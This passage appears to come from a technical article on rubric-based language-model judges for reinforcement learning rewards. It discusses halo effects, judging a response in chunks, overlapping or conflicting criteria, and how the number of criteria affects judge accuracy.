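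The improvement on essays may not matter for training. Both judges gave the essays much lower scores than the human raters did, and reading the whole rubric made them less harsh. Luna's average shortfall shrank from 1.28 levels to 1.05 on a five-level scale. But harshness that applies equally to every rollout has no effect under GRPO.

Longer rubrics did not consistently make whole-rubric judging less accurate. But the sets differ in subject and in how people labelled them, and none has more than ten criteria per response, so these results can't show how accurate a judge would be with 30.

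If the whole rubric is in one request, one failed reply also loses every verdict for that response. DeepSeek lost 24 verdicts to five failed requests. In two other replies, it left out one verdict and gave another twice. A training system needs a rule for missing verdicts that doesn't count them as unmet criteria, since a technical failure would otherwise lower a rollout's reward.

### When one impression colours every score

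When a judge scores several criteria in one call, its overall impression of the response may affect every score. Researchers who study exam marking call this a halo effect. The order of the criteria can also shift the scores, but a halo effect can occur whatever the order.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested for halo effects in a pre-registered study, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. Twelve language models scored 977 Brazilian practice essays on five competencies, giving all five scores in one call. A statistical model estimated each score from the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the competency's difficulty. Sunkavalli then measured how strongly the unexplained parts of the scores correlated across competencies. A higher correlation suggests a stronger halo effect.

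The average correlation was 0.26 for the judges and 0.15 for trained human graders, a difference that just met the registered standard for a larger halo effect in judges. But the human graders had marked different essays, in English, on different traits, so Sunkavalli had language models mark two sets of those essays on the same traits the graders had used.

| Essays | Language models, median | Language models, range | Two human graders |
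|---|---|---|---|
| English set 7 | 0.19 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| English set 8 | 0.37 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No language model showed a stronger halo than the more affected human grader, and most showed a weaker one than either human. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved because the second test was not registered and came after the first result. The measure is also unstable. The same human graders had halo scores between 0 and 0.26 when analysed alone, and between 0.36 and 0.59 when analysed with the language models.

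The effect of separate calls matters more to a developer than whether human graders are worse. When Sunkavalli had six cheaper models score each competency in its own call, the median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with a drop for five of the six models. This test was also exploratory, but it is a fairer comparison than the one with human graders because it used the same essays and models in both conditions.

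A halo limits how much a developer gains by adding criteria. Suppose each of k marks has an error of standard deviation σ, and the errors on any two marks have correlation ρ. The error of their average then has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+(k-1)\rho}{k}}$$

The next table shows this as a share of the error on a single mark. It uses the correlations from Sunkavalli's test only as an illustration, because the unexplained parts of the scores may reflect real strengths as well as errors.

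| Number of criteria | Independent errors | Correlation 0.16 | Correlation 0.31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

Going from 5 to 20 criteria halves the error if the criteria's errors are independent, but removes only about an eighth of it if they have a correlation of 0.31. Separate calls could therefore make a long rubric more useful by making errors less correlated, even if they don't make any single mark more accurate. This would be consistent with Rao and Callison-Burch's results.

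The same problem could affect comparisons, though Sunkavalli did not test them. If a judge compares two responses on six criteria in one prompt, the response that seems better overall may win on all six.

### Dividing the response instead of the rubric

A developer can also narrow the judge's task by showing it one part of the response at a time. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested this on the work of research agents, which search the web and write reports. They took an existing report or a record of the agent's steps, introduced one specific fault, and checked whether a judge scored the original higher. The judge either read everything at once ("holistic" judging) or scored individual steps or chunks of text ("fine-grained" judging).

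The researchers ran both versions with and without a rubric. The table shows how often each judge scored the original report above the faulty one.

| Judge | Whole report, no rubric | Whole report, rubric | Chunks, no rubric | Chunks, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 10.5% | 14.5% | 25.4% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.5% | 39.5% | 37.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.0% | 38.0% | 34.8% | 55.3% |
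| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.5% | 32.5% | 23.2% | 56.9% |

Judging chunks and using the rubric each helped in every case. On records of the agent's steps, judging one step at a time also helped every judge, but the rubric sometimes made results worse. Qwen3-32B's accuracy on single steps fell from 34.3% to 21.4% with the rubric. The researchers suggest that scoring several dimensions can overload a weaker judge when the evidence is spread over a long record.

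Guessing between two versions would be right 50% of the time, so most of the failures were probably ties, which counted as errors. A rubric score in this test was an average over several dimensions, so it could take more values than a single rating. Some of the improvement may therefore come from breaking ties rather than noticing more faults.

Fine-grained judging also misses some faults. It was better than holistic judging at catching missing evidence and poor expression, but worse at catching shallow reflection and reports that strayed from the topic. A judge may need only one paragraph to check a criterion about one fact, but it has to read the whole response to tell whether the response answers the question.

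In *Time to REFLECT*, the judge was most accurate when it reasoned step by step and compared two versions directly, but these settings were among the more expensive. The paper did not vary the number of criteria, so its results don't show when the extra cost becomes too high.

### Criteria that overlap, depend on each other or conflict

A weighted sum treats each criterion as a separate contribution to quality. Chen and colleagues warn in their survey that criteria can interfere with one another in more ways as their number grows.

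Overlapping criteria count the same thing more than once. Suppose a rubric for the note to Marta has two criteria of equal weight, a specific request and a courteous tone. A blunt note with a request and a courteous note without one both score 0.5. If the request is split into "asks for something specific", "says what Marta should do" and "proposes a solution", and all four criteria have equal weight, the blunt note scores 0.75 and the courteous one 0.25. The judge's assessment of each note is the same, but the request now counts three times as much as the tone. Splitting the request also repeats mistakes, because a judge that wrongly detects a request will probably credit all three criteria.

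Some criteria make sense only if the response meets another one. One criterion might require the note to give a time for bringing the dog inside, and another might require that time to suit someone with early shifts. A note that gives no time should miss both, but a judge that sees only the second criterion might credit the note for mentioning shifts. Chen and colleagues cite a paper on the GEAR method, which found that ignoring such dependencies passes false credit on to the reward. A simple remedy is to multiply the mark for the dependent criterion by the mark for its prerequisite, so that the dependent criterion counts only when the response meets both.

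Criteria can also conflict. A limit of 25 words may leave no room to name the barking, explain why it matters, propose a time and offer to talk. A weighted sum settles this with weights that someone chose before seeing the notes. If two conflicting criteria have equal weight, a note earns the same reward for meeting either one, so the policy isn't trained to favor one over the other.

A judge that compares two notes under a principle can count a requirement once even if it is worded three ways, and can decide whether an offer to talk is worth six extra words. But it may settle the same conflict differently in the next pair. A judge that gives one overall score guided by a rubric has the same advantages and drawback, so they come from letting the judge combine the criteria, not from whether it sees one response or two.

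Criteria that are only weakly related to quality can also make the combined score less accurate. Chen and colleagues describe a test that measured success by business conversion rates. Some rubric dimensions predicted conversion well and others hardly at all, and adding them together weakened the signal from the useful ones. Under GRPO, a weak criterion does harm only when its marks vary between rollouts for reasons unrelated to quality. DR Tulu, a system for training research agents, limits its growing list of criteria by filtering them according to how much their marks vary. This reduces the number of judge calls, but variation alone doesn't show whether a criterion is informative or noisy.

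### Evidence from changing the number of criteria

The cleanest way to measure the effect of a longer list would be to add criteria while keeping the responses, judge and method of combining verdicts the same. Two training experiments come fairly close to this. When Anthropic's model rewrote its own answers, the number of principles made no significant difference. When Gunjal and colleagues kept only the essential rubric items, their policy scored slightly lower. Neither experiment tested accuracy on each item, and in both the added text may have mattered more than the number of items.

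Extra criteria can also make a judge less accurate. A survey by Chen and colleagues cites an experiment in which GPT-4o judged 55.6% of JudgeBench pairs correctly without a rubric and 42.9% with carelessly generated rubrics. It also cites a study in which rubric guidance brought only a marginal improvement and took more than eight times the computation. These figures come from the survey's summaries and compare judging with and without a rubric, so they don't show how many criteria it takes before a judge starts to fail.

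The survey also describes a proof that no fixed, finite list of criteria can suit every possible task. For any such list, some measure of quality is uncorrelated with the list's scores. This is a reason to write new criteria for each kind of prompt instead of lengthening one general rubric, but it is a weak argument against rubrics in practice, because the measure of quality in the proof need not resemble anything people care about.
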